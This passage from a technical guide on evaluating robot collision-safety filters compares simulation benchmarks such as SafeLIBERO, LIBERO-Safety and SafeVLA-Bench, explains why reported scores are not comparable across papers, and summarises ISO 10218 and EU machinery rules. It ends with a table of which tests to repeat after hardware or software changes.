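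Simulation can run hundreds of episodes overnight. Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO because objects in the original LIBERO tasks rarely get in the arm's way. They took four tasks from each of four groups (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long) and made two versions of each. In Level I, an obstacle stands near the target object, and in Level II it blocks the path. This gives 32 scenes with 50 random arrangements each, for a total of 1,600 episodes. Episodes continue after a collision, up to a limit of 300 control steps, or 550 for the Long tasks (15 and 27.5 seconds at 20 steps per second).

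SafeLIBERO has a single robot, a Franka Panda, and its obstacles stand still. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, cover more hazards with 75 tasks in five groups:

- gripping objects at a safe place;
- working with a person;
- avoiding objects on a table;
- avoiding a hand that holds an object;
- refusing dangerous instructions.

Each group has three levels. In the two avoidance groups, the obstacles are stationary in the first level, move in the second, and have unfamiliar shapes or poses in the third. In the physical tasks, a violation ends the episode as a failure, so the success rate counts only episodes without violations.

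Cui and colleagues trained each policy on collision-free demonstrations before testing it. π0.5 did best overall, with 58.0 percent success around stationary obstacles on the table and 62.7 percent around moving ones. With stationary obstacles, only 2.7 percent of episodes ended in a collision, so most failures had another cause, such as hesitating until time ran out. Changing the layout of the objects raised the collision rate to 6.3 percent. The tasks with a hand are the most useful addition for testing a filter, although a simulated hand is more predictable than a real one.

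A filter can also make a robot avoid a bottle by tipping the full cup it is carrying. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks for such side effects in unmodified LIBERO and RoboCasa-365 tasks. It records forces and positions during each task, then applies up to eight rules. For example, contact forces must stay below 200 newtons, objects unrelated to the task may move by at most 5 mm, and a held object may tilt by at most 15 degrees. Each rule applies only where it makes sense, so a robot may tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

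Among the 18 policies they tested on LIBERO, 15 succeeded in more than 90 percent of episodes, yet these 15 broke a rule in 18 to 28 percent of episodes. On the kitchen tasks of RoboCasa-365, 38 to 56 percent of successful episodes broke one. Fan and colleagues also score how serious the worst violation was. For contact force F, the score rises from 0 at 200 newtons to 1 at 400 newtons:

severity = min{1, (F − 200)/200}.

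A contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and one of 500 newtons scores 1, although both count as one violation.

The share of safe episodes depends heavily on the limits. With a force limit of 100 newtons, 61 percent of LIBERO episodes were safe on average, compared with 78 percent at 200 newtons and 87 percent at 500. The ranking of the policies changed less. Typical force violations on LIBERO lasted a single control step, or 50 ms, so a slower logger could miss them. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful episode of every policy broke a rule. Such a result may mean that the task requires a contact the rules forbid, and an engineer should check this before blaming the policy or the filter.

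### Why scores from different papers cannot be compared

Four studies ran unmodified π0.5 on SafeLIBERO and reported different rates of collision avoidance.

| Study | What counts as a collision | Episodes without one |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, full commands | The obstacle moves | 17.1% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | The obstacle moves more than 1 mm | 16.6% |
| Zhen and colleagues | Any object irrelevant to the task moves more than 1 cm | 21.3% |
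| Wilkinson and colleagues | Visible surfaces overlap, or the obstacle moves without a recorded contact | 23.1% |

The 1 mm rule comes from the benchmark code that Hu and colleagues released. The code adds up an object's movements along the three axes, so a shift of 0.4 mm along each counts as 1.2 mm, although the object has moved only 0.7 mm. Because the rule also counts cases where the object moves without the robot touching it directly, it can understate how many contacts a filter prevents. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests with moving hazards, the robot had touched the hazard in 82 percent of flagged episodes without the filter and 48 percent with it.

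Wilkinson and colleagues excluded contacts with the invisible parts of the simulator's shapes. They also changed the criteria for task success, ran the controllers at 100 steps per second instead of 20, and gave AEGIS the correct name of the obstacle. Unmodified π0.5 completed 49.1 percent of tasks in their tests and 60.0 percent in Agarwal and Raghunathan's. Someone who compared the baseline from one paper with the filtered result from the other could mistake this 11-point gap for an effect of the filter.

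In *SafeHarness* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the robot's program, and separate software checks each planned route against the obstacle. With GPT-6 Astra, SafeHarness completed 81.2 percent of SafeLIBERO tasks and avoided collisions in 91.9 percent of episodes. The paper compares these results with 67.5 and 68.9 percent for AEGIS, the same figures that Hu and colleagues published. But the SafeHarness tests used 10 episodes per scene instead of 50 and allowed 900 steps per episode, while most of the AEGIS tasks had a 300-step limit. Successful SafeHarness runs took about 400 steps on average. Xu and colleagues also tested their system without the safety checks, and found that the checks raised collision avoidance from 34.4 to 91.9 percent. This comparison is much stronger evidence than the one with AEGIS, because the scenes, time limit and language model were the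 same.

Results differ even more between benchmarks. π0.5 collided in 2.7 percent of LIBERO-Safety's episodes with stationary tabletop obstacles and in about 83 percent of SafeLIBERO's. The main reason for the lower rate is probably that Cui and colleagues had trained π0.5 on demonstrations that avoid obstacles.

The relative reduction in collisions varies less between tests than the raw collision rates do. AEGIS reduced π0.5's collision rate by 62 percent in Hu and colleagues' tests with full commands, by 63 percent in Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests and by 65 percent in Wilkinson and colleagues' tests. Three tests of one filter are too few to establish a general rule, but they are a reason to compare each result with the baseline in the same paper. To choose between two filters, an engineer should run both with the same policy, episodes, obstacle data and time limit.

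### What machine-safety rules require

Good test results do not make a filter a safety device in the legal sense. In February 2025, the International Organization for Standardization published the third edition of ISO 10218-1, its safety standard for industrial robots (ISO, 2025). Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) calls this the first major revision since 2011. Functional safety concerns the parts of a control system that must work correctly to prevent injury, such as an emergency stop.

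The standard treats a robot as an incomplete machine because the hazards also depend on the gripper, the objects and the surroundings. ISO excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, so a household robot needs other standards even if its arm comes from a factory. ISO also excludes robots made before the new edition was published, which matters for a laboratory with older arms. The companion standard, ISO 10218-2:2025, covers the complete installation.

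ISO 10218-2 now includes the limits on force and pressure for each part of the body in contact between robots and people, which ISO first published in ISO/TS 15066. The limits for a brief impact, after which the person can move away, are generally twice those for a trapped body part. Fan and colleagues borrowed this factor of two for their severity score, but they stress that their 200-newton limit is only a stand-in for use in simulation, not a certification.

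ISO 13849-1 grades the control system behind each safety function by performance level, from a to e. The level reflects the probability of a dangerous failure, one that leaves the function unable to act when needed. At level d, which the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 required by default, this probability is below one in a million per hour. Showing this by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 3 million hours (340 years) without a dangerous failure. Manufacturers instead rely on known component failure rates, duplicate channels that check each other, automatic fault detection and a controlled software process.

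A research filter on an ordinary computer usually has none of these. The operating system can delay it, one faulty cable can freeze its camera image, and it has no second channel to detect a wrongly computed distance. A CBF proof assumes none of these faults occurs. The vision model is harder still to certify, since it can make mistakes even when all the hardware works.

In the EU, Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery replaces the Machinery Directive. As corrected in 2023, it applies from 20 January 2027. Engineers planning a product launch should check for later amendments. The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". According to the sales page for EN ISO 10218-1:2025, the European edition of ISO 10218-1, meeting a standard creates a legal presumption of conformity only if the EU's Official Journal cites that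 standard.

The practical solution is to run the filter within the robot's own certified limits. Many industrial arms have certified functions that limit speed, force and workspace, and stop the arm if it exceeds a limit. These functions still work if the filter software crashes. The engineer sets the limits to protect people whatever command the filter sends, and adds a fence or a certified scanner where the limits are not enough. The filter is there to protect cups, shelves and the arm itself, and to prevent needless stops.

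The right speed limit depends on the installation. Under the energy limits in PACS, a robot forearm with 3 kg of moving mass that could trap a hand against a shelf has to stay below about 0.1 m/s, unless a barrier keeps hands out. To test the certified functions, the engineer switches the filter off and commands the fastest motion towards each boundary. The functions have to stop the arm with the filter off.

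Robots in published research do not always have a collision filter. Physical Intelligence ran its π0.5 policy without one, according to its paper, although the arms may have had force limits or a supervisor with a stop button.

### When to test again

A change to the robot's body can invalidate an earlier test result even if the filter's code stays the same. The engineer can repeat only the tests that the change affects.

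| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New gripper, bracket or cable | Geometry, stopping distance, paired episodes |
| Heavier or longer object | Geometry with the object, stopping distance, paired episodes |
| Moved base or camera | Geometry, obstacle position, paired episodes |
| New policy weights | Units and coordinate frames, paired episodes |
| New computer or software version | Delay, injected faults, a sample of paired episodes |
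| New arm | Everything, including the certified limits |

A small change can affect several parts of the test. Suppose a new gripper is 6 cm longer and 0.5 kg heavier. The extra length puts the fingertips outside the old collision model, and the extra weight can increase the arm's stopping distance. If the arm's deceleration falls from 5 to 4 m/s², the required gap in the hand example grows from 28.5 to 31.6 cm. The 28.5 cm margin would then be too small, even if the engineer had updated the gripper's shape correctly.
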